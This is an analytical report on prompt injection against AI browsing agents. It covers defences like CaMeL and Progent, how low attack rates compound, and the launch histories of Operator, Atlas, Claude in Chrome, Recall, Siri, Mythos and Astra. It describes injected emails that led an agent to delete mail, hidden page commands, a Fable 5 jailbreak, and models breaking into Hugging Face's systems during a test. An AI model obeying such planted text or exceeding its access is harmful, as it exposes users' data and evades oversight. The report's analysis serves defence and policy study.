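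Kurakin and colleagues made the attacker's job easier by switching off the filters that normally surround Gemini and by choosing mostly harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than a bank transfer. In a smaller experiment with the filters on, the attacker was allowed 25 tries against an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and succeeded on 6 of 80 tasks.

Many agents also run on models far less robust than the leaders. Three downloadable models, including Kimi K3, each resisted attacks in only 1% of the tasks at the full budget. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of older and newer models, attacks compromised the agent in 19.6% of runs on average.

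### Defences that hold, and what they cost

Some defences don't rely on the model recognising an attack. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a request roughly like this: find Bob's email address in the team's messages and tell him that the meeting is at three.

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program: read the messages, extract the address, send the note.
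2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, the software checks those labels against fixed rules and allows or blocks the action.

The model that writes the plan never reads a stranger's text, so that text can't add a step to the plan. At most, it can supply a false address for Bob. A rule against sending messages to addresses found in untrusted text would prevent this, but it would also block Bob's real address, which comes from the same messages.

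Ma and colleagues measured this drawback. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack, and the share of attacks that succeeded, using whichever of a fixed and an adapted attack succeeded more often. Progent, a milder defence, limits which tools the agent may call for a given request.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% done, 22.6% hijacked | 38.6% done, 0.8% hijacked | 78.9% done, 4.6% hijacked |
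| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% done, 8.7% hijacked | 52.6% done, 1.8% hijacked | 73.7% done, 1.8% hijacked |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% done, 1.8% hijacked | 40.4% done, 0.5% hijacked | 63.2% done, 0.5% hijacked |

Going by the bottom row, a vendor that adopted CaMeL would prevent about one more hijacking per hundred attacks, but its agent would fail at 30 more of every hundred tasks. Few customers would welcome that trade. The argument for CaMeL is that it should keep working against attackers much stronger than the low-effort one in this test, which is hard for a vendor to advertise.

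*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all attacks while keeping task performance comparable. The table contradicts this, at least for the small and mid-sized models that Ma and colleagues tested. A stronger model may write better plans and lose less performance.

The loss is largest when the user wants the agent to work things out for itself. If the user asks it to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, nobody can write the plan before reading the list. Such requests are also the most dangerous. With no defence, fixed attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time (in a sample of only 24) when the user let outside content determine the action, compared with 43.3% when the user spelled everything out.

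Progent reduced performance far more on a second, more open-ended set of tasks, where the same agent's completion rate fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. A newer defence, ROPE, which lets a sensitive value through only if it traces back to the user, kept the rate at 43.3% and let only 2.9% of attacks succeed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ROPE lowered the completion rate more, from 36.7% to 25%. Some of the researchers who ran the test also designed ROPE, so another group should repeat it. If the result holds up, the loss of performance from defending agents is shrinking.

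Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the page before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent whose planner writes out every branch in advance, including what to do if a cookie banner appears. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without this restriction, the restricted agent completed 28% on the first try and 57% when it had five tries. Planted text could no longer give the agent new instructions, but a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement could still lead it down one of the plan's own branches to the attacker's website.

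Vendors can also restrict an agent without redesigning it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends limits that no text can override, such as restricting which tools the agent can use, alongside filters that catch only some attacks. It repeats a rule of thumb that an agent becomes especially dangerous when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages out. Removing any one of the three blocks the usual form of data theft. An email agent, for example, could read only trusted senders or write only to approved recipients, but either limit would rule out much of what people want from it. Asking the user to approve each risky step preserves more of what the agent can do, but the Forum warns that users may click through these requests, creating only an illusion of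 oversight.

### What a low rate adds up to

An attack success rate of 1% sounds small. But if each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If each attack has a 0.3% chance, the figure is about 26% for 100 attacks and 95% for 1,000. To keep the chance below 1% over 100 attacks, the vendor would need to reduce the success rate per attack to roughly one in 10,000.

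Real attacks are rarely independent. Suppose one attack text in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. Someone who picks a text at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, rather than the 63% chance they would have if each attempt independently had a 1% chance. But once anyone knows which text works, they can send it to a million users and hijack every agent that reads it. Real attacks fall between this extreme and full independence. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the more robust models, at least half worked again, but not all.

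Attackers who learn from earlier tries succeed more often than they would if each try were independent. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in 87% of tasks after 150 tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that figure should have fallen to about 74% after 320 tries, but Kurakin and colleagues found 66%. With only 100 tasks, the gap could be partly luck, but it is what one would expect from attackers who share what they learn.

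### From a success rate to losses

The expected harm that a vendor weighs against the cost of a delay is roughly

number of attacks × success rate × average loss per success

Security tests measure the share of attacks that succeed, but losses also depend on how many attacks an agent meets. An agent that falls for 5% of attacks and meets 10 a month is hijacked once every two months on average. An agent that falls for only 0.5% but meets 10,000 a month is hijacked 50 times a month. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that attackers had not yet adopted prompt injection to a significant extent, which would have kept losses low whatever the tests found. The number of attacks can rise quickly, and popular agents are more attractive targets.

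An attack's success rate also differs between a test and ordinary use. Competitors in the Gray Swan contest saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas a criminal has to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they did not test attackers who respond to what the agent does next. A finished product may also have filters, approval requests and monitoring that a bare model lacks. Gray Swan's latest contest, a three-week bounty described in *Beam Model Technical Report*, targets production agents, so it should give a better estimate of the success rate.

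## Launch histories of web-browsing agents

Prompt injection alone did not determine when companies released their browser agents. None of them had a fix for it, yet they released similar agents at different times. OpenAI offered the agent in its Atlas browser to every customer on three paid plans on the first day. Anthropic initially gave its browser agent to 1,000 people and took a year to call it finished.

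| Agent | First outside users | Wider release | General availability | Action without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use (Anthropic) | October 22, 2024: public beta for developers | same day | August 19, 2026 | up to the developer |
| Operator (OpenAI) | January 23, 2025: limited research preview | March 11, 2025: selected developers | none; ChatGPT agent absorbed it | minor steps; asks before purchases and emails |
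| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | July 17, 2025 | July 2025: paid plans | same release, with no preview label | minor steps; asks before purchases and emails |
| Atlas agent mode (OpenAI) | October 21, 2025: preview on Plus, Pro and Business plans | same day | none by March 2026; Atlas closed August 9, 2026 | minor steps; asks before many important actions |
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | August 26, 2025: 1,000 users | November 24, 2025: all Max users; December 18: all paid plans | August 26, 2026 | experimental option in the pilot; on by default from August 2026 |

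### A quick beta and a slower preview

Anthropic launched first, with computer use, a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the cursor. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic called the feature experimental and error-prone, and opened it to developers the same day. Its *Developing a computer use model* names prompt injection as a concern and tells developers to take precautions, but argues for releasing early so that the company could start on safety problems "before the stakes are too high". The stakes were fairly low at the time, since Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work on which people score 70% to 75%.

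OpenAI had not yet released a web-browsing agent in November 2024, when Bloomberg reported that its executives had told staff to expect one called Operator in January, first as a research preview and through an API (a connection that lets developers build a model into their own software). On January 7, 2025, The Information reported that worries about prompt injection had delayed the launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024, updated January 7, 2025) covers both reports. Landymore's *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”* gives a fuller account of the second, in which an OpenAI employee explained that an agent in control of a computer faces more attacks than a chatbot and does more damage once hijacked.

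Operator came out on January 23, in the month Bloomberg's sources had given, so it was not delayed relative to the only plan on record.

The two reports can both be true. OpenAI may have postponed the launch before November, in which case January was already the delayed date. That would fit Landymore's observation that OpenAI was among the first to work on agents but let Microsoft and Anthropic release theirs first. Or the launch may have slipped by a few weeks from a date that never leaked. The Information's report is still unusually good evidence that prompt injection postponed an agent, because it came from inside the company before anyone was writing a launch post. But it doesn't give the missed date, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay lasted two weeks or six months.

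The developers' version did miss a January release. It came out on March 11, seven weeks after the preview, and only for selected developers. In a note added to Operator's system card that day, OpenAI warned that a successful prompt injection could do more harm through the API, since developers might run the model outside a browser, on their own machines. OpenAI did not say that this risk caused the delay.

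Some people at OpenAI thought that Anthropic had been reckless. Landymore repeats The Information's report that employees were taken aback by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude, and according to The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that his own company would have received "tons of hate" for a similar release. Their criticism deserves less weight because Anthropic was a competitor that had beaten them to market. The two products also had different users. A developer can run an agent on a spare machine with nothing worth stealing on it, which is roughly what Anthropic advised. When OpenAI released its own version for developers, it supplied an isolated set-up and gave similar advice.

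### What OpenAI knew when it launched Operator

Before the January launch, OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios, each of which had succeeded against an older version. The attacks succeeded in 62% of scenarios when the model had no protection, 47% when its instructions included warnings, and 23%, or about seven scenarios, against the finished model. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the failures by hand and judged only one truly concerning. A separate monitor, which watches the screen and pauses the agent when it detects a possible attack, caught that one.

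Different readers could therefore take the same result to mean that the agent was hijacked in nearly a quarter of tests, or that it had one real problem, which was already covered. Anyone who writes a rule tying release to an attack success rate has to specify which interpretation applies.

The monitor caught all but one of the testers' 77 attacks. It also stopped the agent on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If false alarms occur at random, a task that passes through 50 screens has roughly a 15% chance of at least one needless pause. After one testing session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the share that the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a single day, though the 99% covers only attacks that someone had already found. If engineers can update a filter that quickly, a bad result in the last week before a launch need not delay it.

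In May 2025 OpenAI put a newer model into Operator and ran the same 31 scenarios. It reported that susceptibility fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one scenario.

### ChatGPT agent and Atlas

OpenAI's next agent did worse than Operator on some of the tests, and OpenAI released it to more people. ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the share of attacks that each model resisted when browsing by sight:

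| Attack | Operator, January model | Operator, May model | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Stealing data the agent must first go and fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

In the bottom two rows, the ones a customer would worry about, the new agent was easier to steal from than the version of Operator from two months earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that a successful attack could also do more harm than before, because the agent had more tools at once. A company that required each product to be at least as safe as the last would have held the agent back.

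OpenAI instead added safeguards outside the model. It switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not steal from it, and limited the terminal to downloading images and certain datasets. It kept "watch mode", which pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks away. In tests, the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction. The table's figures cover only the model, so the whole product may well have been safer than Operator, but OpenAI published no attack rate for the whole product.

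With Atlas, released in October 2025, OpenAI moved its agent from a remote browser into the user's own. The launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), contains no attack rates and refers readers to the July system card. Anyone with a Mac and a ChatGPT account could install the browser, but only Plus, Pro and Business customers could use agent mode, which OpenAI labelled a preview. The agent could not run code, download files, install extensions or access saved passwords. OpenAI wrote in the post that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". The next day, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

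Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, welcomed OpenAI's candour but doubted that its protections would work. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) describes his attempts to use the agent on GitHub and an online banking site. Watch mode did not seem to start on either, and the agent kept going after he switched to another application. This was one person's trial in launch week, and OpenAI may have since fixed the problem. Still, it matters whether restrictions like watch mode worked at launch, because they were OpenAI's main argument for releasing the agent without a fix for prompt injection. According to *OpenAI looks for its “Google Chrome” moment with new Atlas web browser*, users could also let the agent work in the background without oversight.

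Two days after the launch, Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, reported one of the first successful attacks. A user had hidden a "copy to clipboard" command behind a button on a web page. When the agent clicked the button, it replaced the clipboard's contents with a malicious link, which a victim might later paste and follow. OpenAI gave the agent a separate clipboard on October 28, a week after the launch, according to the release notes in its *ChatGPT Atlas*. Both the flaw and the repair were ordinary, and they followed the pattern that the economists' models predict for software with cheap patches.

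OpenAI had no comparable fix for prompt injection. In December, after retraining the model against attacks like the resignation letter, it wrote that the problem would probably never be fully solved, but it kept agent mode on sale. It advised users against broad requests, such as asking the agent to review their emails and do whatever was needed. In February 2026, OpenAI made the agent less "lazy" so that it would persist with tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails for action items. That request is narrower than the one OpenAI had warned about, but a stranger could still plant an instruction in any of those emails.

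### Why OpenAI closed Atlas

Atlas stopped working on August 9, 2026, less than ten months after its launch. Anyone who remembered the December statement might guess that the security problem was the reason.

OpenAI gave a different reason for shutting down its Atlas browser. Its notice to users, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, says that the browser's agent functions are moving into ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reports that the company is merging three programs into one desktop app and cutting side projects to catch up with Anthropic. In an internal memo quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo complained that "fragmentation has been slowing us down". The notice to users mentions security only to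 warn that an abandoned browser may stop getting updates.

OpenAI's next steps support its stated reason for closing Atlas. If prompt injection had been the reason, the company would have taken abilities away from its agent. But the browser in the new desktop app can log in to accounts and download files, and Atlas's agent could not download anything. OpenAI also added a second browser that runs on its own servers, which may limit the damage from some attacks, though the agent in it still reads strangers' web pages. The closing of Atlas is therefore not evidence that prompt injection makes companies withdraw agents from the market.

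### A thousand users first

On August 26, 2025, Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome (later Claude in Chrome), a browser agent that runs as a Google Chrome extension. It went to 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025).

Anthropic wrote in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that it had to fix some vulnerabilities before general availability, and that it wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero" before widening access. No other company in this comparison set itself a public standard that was as close to testable. But Anthropic didn't specify a number, so it could later decide for itself when it had met the standard.

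The pilot's figures explain Anthropic's caution. Anthropic tried 123 attacks in 29 scenarios, and 23.6% succeeded when Claude had no special safeguards. In one, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without checking with the user. New safeguards stopped that attack and cut the overall success rate to 11.2%. They also cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four kinds of browser-specific attack, such as instructions hidden in a tab's title or an invisible form field. Anthropic also barred Claude from financial, adult and pirate sites, and had it ask the user before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data.

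An 11.2% rate did not persuade Willison, who had predicted two days earlier that nobody could build this kind of agent safely. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025), he did credit Anthropic for spending most of its announcement on the risks.

Access then widened quickly for a pilot. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) list four expansions: to 10,000 users on September 16, everyone left on the Max waiting list on September 29, all Max subscribers on November 24, and all paid plans on December 18. With the two September expansions, Anthropic announced a better model and features such as longer workflows and the ability to work across several tabs, but it published no new attack rates.

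In November, Anthropic reported much lower attack success rates and wrote that the improvements had informed its decision to move from research preview to beta. Against the best combination of model and safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded, a rate the company still called a "meaningful risk". It nevertheless extended the beta to Pro, Team and Enterprise customers 24 days later.

Claude's permission to act alone also grew in stages. The pilot had an experimental "autonomous mode" that kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. From November, users could approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out. In August 2026 Anthropic added automatic approval, in which a classifier compares each step with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. Anthropic promises in *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* that Claude will still ask before making a purchase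 or sharing personal data.

General availability came with automatic approval as the default setting. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says the improved defences gave the company the confidence to take this step. Anthropic's blog index dates the post August 26, 2026, exactly a year after the pilot began. The company released a separate browser for Claude inside its desktop app on the same day, and a week earlier, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), it had taken computer use out of beta after 22 months. Test results may explain why Claude in Chrome could leave beta that summer, but they can hardly explain why it did so on the anniversary of the pilot.

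### Why the test figures don't form a curve

It is tempting to put 23.6%, 11.2%, 1.4% and 0.3% in a row and read off a year of steady progress. But Anthropic changed the test twice along the way:

| Published | Attacks | Weaker set-up | Stronger set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 fixed cases | no safeguards: 23.6% | pilot safeguards: 11.2% |
| November 2025 | automated attacker, 100 tries per environment | Sonnet 4, pilot safeguards: 10.7% | Opus 4.5, new safeguards: 1.4% |
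| August 2026 | stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5, best November 2025 safeguards: 16.7% | 2026 models, newest safeguards: 0% to 0.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025 appears in two rows. Attackers beat it 1.4% of the time in one test and 16.7% of the time in the other, so the choice of test changed the result twelvefold while the product stayed nearly the same. (Nearly, because Anthropic let the model reason at length in the later test. It had also switched to a more capable grading system, with a manual review of successful attacks.)

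Scaling the results cannot correct for the change of test. Statisticians use this method when the basket of goods behind a price index changes, pricing both baskets in the same month and scaling one series to fit the other. Here, Opus 4.5 gives a scaling factor of 16.7 / 1.4, or about 12. Applying it to the pilot's set-up, which scored 10.7% in November, predicts that about 128% of the newer attacks would have succeeded, which is impossible. The method fails because the new attacks were different in kind, and there is no reason why they should be twelve times as effective against every model.

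Comparisons within one row are sound, and they show that the pilot's safeguards halved the rate in August 2025 and that later safeguards reduced it by a considerably larger proportion. In November, the new safeguards lowered the rate more than the new model did. Adding them to the old model, Sonnet 4, lowered its rate from 10.7% to 2.0%, whereas moving to Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards lowered it only to 7.6%. The headline figure of 1.4% applied only to users who chose Opus 4.5, and the rate for those who chose the faster Haiku 4.5 was 2.4%.

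The zeros in the last row also need careful interpretation. Anthropic found a success rate of 0.3% for attacks on its Fable 5 model, which requires at least 286 attacks, since one success in 285 would round to 0.4%. If Opus 5 faced about 300 independent attacks and resisted them all, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand, found that all were in low-severity scenarios, and called prompt injection "a moving target".

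Paying customers used Claude in Chrome through the winter, when, according to the later test, skilled attackers could hijack even the best available set-up 16.7% of the time. Anthropic could not have known that figure in November, because nobody had yet written the attacks used in that test. But a company that widens access whenever its current test looks good will tend to find out afterwards how much the test understated the risk.

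The figures also can't be used to rank the two companies. OpenAI measured Operator's 23% after training the model against such attacks, using scenarios in which attacks had succeeded against older versions. Anthropic measured Claude's 23.6% before adding any safeguards, using a different set of scenarios.

### Comet, Chrome and Brave

Perplexity, an AI search company much smaller than OpenAI, was quicker than either. It released its browser, Comet, to subscribers on its most expensive plan in July 2025. It made Comet free for everyone that October, even though researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, had by then publicly demonstrated a serious vulnerability. According to Nolan, an attacker could hide commands in a web page, and when a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant might carry them out and expose the user's email. Brave later showed that commands hidden in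 images could also reach the assistant through screenshots.

Brave had a commercial interest in publicising a competitor's flaws, but it was also slow to release its own agent. It waited until December 2025, and then offered the agent only in the test version of its browser, where it was off by default and ran in a separate profile without the user's existing logins.

Google took even longer to release an agent in Chrome. The Decoder reported in November 2024 that Google planned to launch "Project Jarvis", a Chrome-based agent for shopping and booking travel, the next month. Google did show such an agent that December, called Project Mariner, but only to a small group of testers. Ordinary Chrome users got a Gemini assistant during 2025, and in late January 2026 Google let it click and type on its own for paying subscribers in the United States.

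These three companies fit the economic account of launch timing fairly well. Google already has the most widely used browser, so it loses little by waiting and could lose a great deal of trust by launching an unsafe agent. Perplexity had few users and badly needed more. Brave's selling point is privacy, so a hijacked inbox would hurt it more than it would hurt most companies. But an explanation is easy to fit to three companies, and large companies are slow for many reasons unrelated to safety.

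### Who was cautious, and when

In January 2025, OpenAI's staff thought Anthropic was careless. By October, Anthropic was admitting people from a waiting list, while OpenAI opened agent mode to everyone on three plans at once. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025) called Anthropic's approach a "cautious step". Within a year, Anthropic appears to have gone from the less cautious of the two companies to the more cautious.

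The swap between the two companies comes partly from comparing different release steps. Anthropic reached its first outside users before OpenAI both times, by three months with computer use and by eight weeks with an agent in the user's own browser. It was relaxed about developers in 2024 and careful with ordinary subscribers in 2025, but these attitudes are compatible because the users were different. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* points out that Anthropic, like OpenAI, relied mainly on users to watch for problems.

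OpenAI's side of the reversal is harder to explain, because test results account for only part of its move in six months from a small consumer preview to a launch across paid plans. All three browsing scores were better in July than in January, but two had fallen since May, and a third of the attacks in the hardest category still succeeded against the new agent. Perhaps its monitors had improved so much that the model's own scores no longer mattered, but OpenAI did not publish a score for the complete product, which could have shown this.

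Competition explains the Atlas launch better. *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* (Oreskovic, 2025) presents the browser as an attempt to make ChatGPT the place where people start online. Comet was already out, and Google had put Gemini into Chrome. People also keep their bookmarks, passwords and habits in a browser, so a company that attracts users early may keep them. OpenAI launched Atlas only on the Mac, with Windows and phone versions to follow, which is consistent with the company being in a hurry.

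Anthropic faced the same rivals, however, and began with a pilot of 1,000 users. It may have had less to gain from speed, since its extension works inside Chrome and users don't have to switch browsers. Competition pushed Anthropic too. When it announced the pilot, it cited the arrival of other companies' browser agents as a reason safety work was urgent, and it meant to do that work through the pilot.

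Product readiness explains many of the preview labels. The first Operator model completed 38.1% of the OSWorld tasks, and OpenAI said it did best on short, repetitive jobs. An agent that fails at most of what people ask it to do would be labeled a "research preview" even if prompt injection were not a risk. Readiness is a less convincing explanation for why Claude in Chrome stayed in beta from November 2025 to August 2026, since paying customers had long been using it for real work by then.

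Competition seems to best explain OpenAI's release dates in the second half of 2025, while test results seem to best explain Anthropic's move to beta and its late decision to let Claude approve its own actions. Neither company waited for a near-zero attack success rate before its first release to ordinary users. Both limited who could use their agents or what the agents could do, and relaxed those limits later.

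The longest delay in these histories that prompt injection could have caused is the year between Claude in Chrome's pilot and its general availability. Customers on ordinary paid plans could use a beta less than four months after the pilot began. Both figures are upper limits, because they assume that Anthropic would otherwise have released a finished product to everyone in August 2025, when the extension could not yet work in more than one tab at a time.

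## Products that were postponed, restricted or withheld

Outside the browser market, companies have delayed AI products for months or withheld them from most customers, and several cited safety as the reason. The best-documented delay involved a Windows feature that takes no actions.

### Recall and a flaw with a known repair

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a way to search everything a user had seen on her computer. The feature takes a screenshot every few seconds, and a model on the computer indexes its contents so she can later find a chart, for example, by describing it. Recall doesn't click, send or buy anything, so it isn't an AI agent. Microsoft planned to ship it on June 18, 2024, with a new line of laptops, switched on by default.

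Security researchers who tried an early version found that Recall kept the text from its screenshots in an ordinary database, which any program running under the user's account could read. One of them, Alexander Hagenah, published a small tool called TotalRecall that copied all of it. Malware can normally capture a bank statement only when the victim opens it, but with Recall it could have collected statements opened over several weeks at once.

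Microsoft at first kept Recall's planned launch date of June 18, 2024. On June 7 it promised to leave the feature off unless users turned it on, and to require a face scan, fingerprint or PIN. On June 13 it postponed the launch. That same day, its president, Brad Smith, answered questions in Congress about the company's security failures. Microsoft then promised a test version for October, moved it to December, and released it on November 22. The general release came on April 25, 2025, 311 days after the planned date.

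By then, engineers had rebuilt the storage so that Recall encrypted the screenshots, protected the keys with the computer's security chip, and opened the database only in an isolated part of memory after the user had confirmed their identity. This fixed the flaw that Hagenah had used and barely reduced the feature's usefulness. Some weaknesses remained. When Tom's Hardware tested the preview in December 2024, a filter meant to avoid saving card numbers failed to catch some of them. People whose messages appear on a Recall user's screen also can't stop Recall from saving those messages, and in May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall's screenshots for that reason.

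This was almost certainly a safety delay, because Microsoft had published a release date, outsiders had demonstrated the flaw, and the feature shipped after the repair. Ordinary testing probably took up some of the 311 days, but it does not explain the first postponement.

However, this was a design mistake that Microsoft's engineers knew how to fix, whereas nobody knows how to fix prompt injection. Microsoft still missed its October target for the test version.

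### What held up Siri

The new version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, would be an agent. In Apple's June 2024 demonstration, a user asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri found the answer by combining an email with live flight data. Apple also promised that Siri would take actions inside other apps. It said these features would come over the following year, and the press expected them in spring 2025. In March 2025, Apple announced that they were taking longer than it had expected.

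Apple attributed the delay to reliability problems. In interviews that June, Craig Federighi, its head of software, said the company had a working version that made too many mistakes, so it was moving to a different architecture. Bloomberg had already reported that a Siri executive had told staff the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time.

Willison, the programmer who later tested Atlas, had a hunch that the real problem was prompt injection, because Siri would have access to private data, process messages from strangers and be able to take actions. He cited no inside information.

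Apple delayed both Siri's question-answering and its actions, which counts against his guess. It could have removed much of the danger by releasing a Siri that answered questions about the user's mail but couldn't send anything. One would expect Apple to delay both if the whole system was unreliable. A failure rate of a fifth or more is also reason enough to delay an assistant.

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the new Siri would be built on Google's Gemini models and arrive during that year. It was then at least nine months late. A better model might well fix the mistakes, but it wouldn't remove the risk of prompt injection. (Recent Gemini models are harder to hijack than most, so the change doesn't rule out prompt injection as one worry among several.)

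Customers sued Apple in March 2025 over advertisements for features they hadn't received. A vendor that has advertised a release has more to lose by delaying it than one that has kept its plans private.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because it worried that the model was too good at hacking and that customers might use it against others. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, which included up to $100 million in credits, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first.

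Two months later, Anthropic sold a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it came with guardrails that pass questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also offered the same model under the name Mythos 5, without some of those safeguards.

Anthropic never published a planned release date, so the company is the only source for the length of the delay. Amodei has said it lasted four months. If it ended with Fable 5's release on June 9, it must have begun around February 9. The public first heard of Mythos two months after that, so outsiders can confirm only the second half of the delay.

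Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on how dangerous Mythos Preview was in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It separated two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. On an index built from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

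The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would need to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

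So the danger was real, though perhaps smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggested. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in April, a model on the trend would match it by about November. Withholding it could not stop other models from reaching the same level of hacking ability, but it could give defenders a head start. Some people thought even this was too optimistic. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) points to the progress of models that anyone can download, and *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) cites two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity.

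Fable 5 could still hack, so its safety depended on guardrails, which apparently failed within days. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* says someone seems to have jailbroken the model (found a way past its safeguards) shortly after release, though it accepts that the slow rollout was justified. On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak that opened up Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). By the end of June, Mythos was back for a limited group, but Fable 5 was still off.

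By September, Anthropic faced the opposite pressure, as customers complained that Fable refused too many legitimate requests. It released an update with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) presents this as a loosening of the safeguards. The filters could also have become better at distinguishing legitimate requests from harmful ones, and the drop in interventions is not enough to tell which happened.

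Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, is more cynical. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he complains that Anthropic called its model dangerous, "tacked some guardrails on", and sold it, much as OpenAI had done with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Epoch AI's numbers make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the danger, but they don't show whether the company also welcomed the publicity.

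### Four weeks for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, is better documented. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written policy on dangerous capabilities, "critical" means roughly that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help. The policy requires stronger safeguards before OpenAI may release such a model.

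Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who confirmed that OpenAI had told the government it planned to delay the release. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. No planned release date was public, but if the model was otherwise ready on August 7, the delay was 27 days. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July, and that pause may have delayed the release further.

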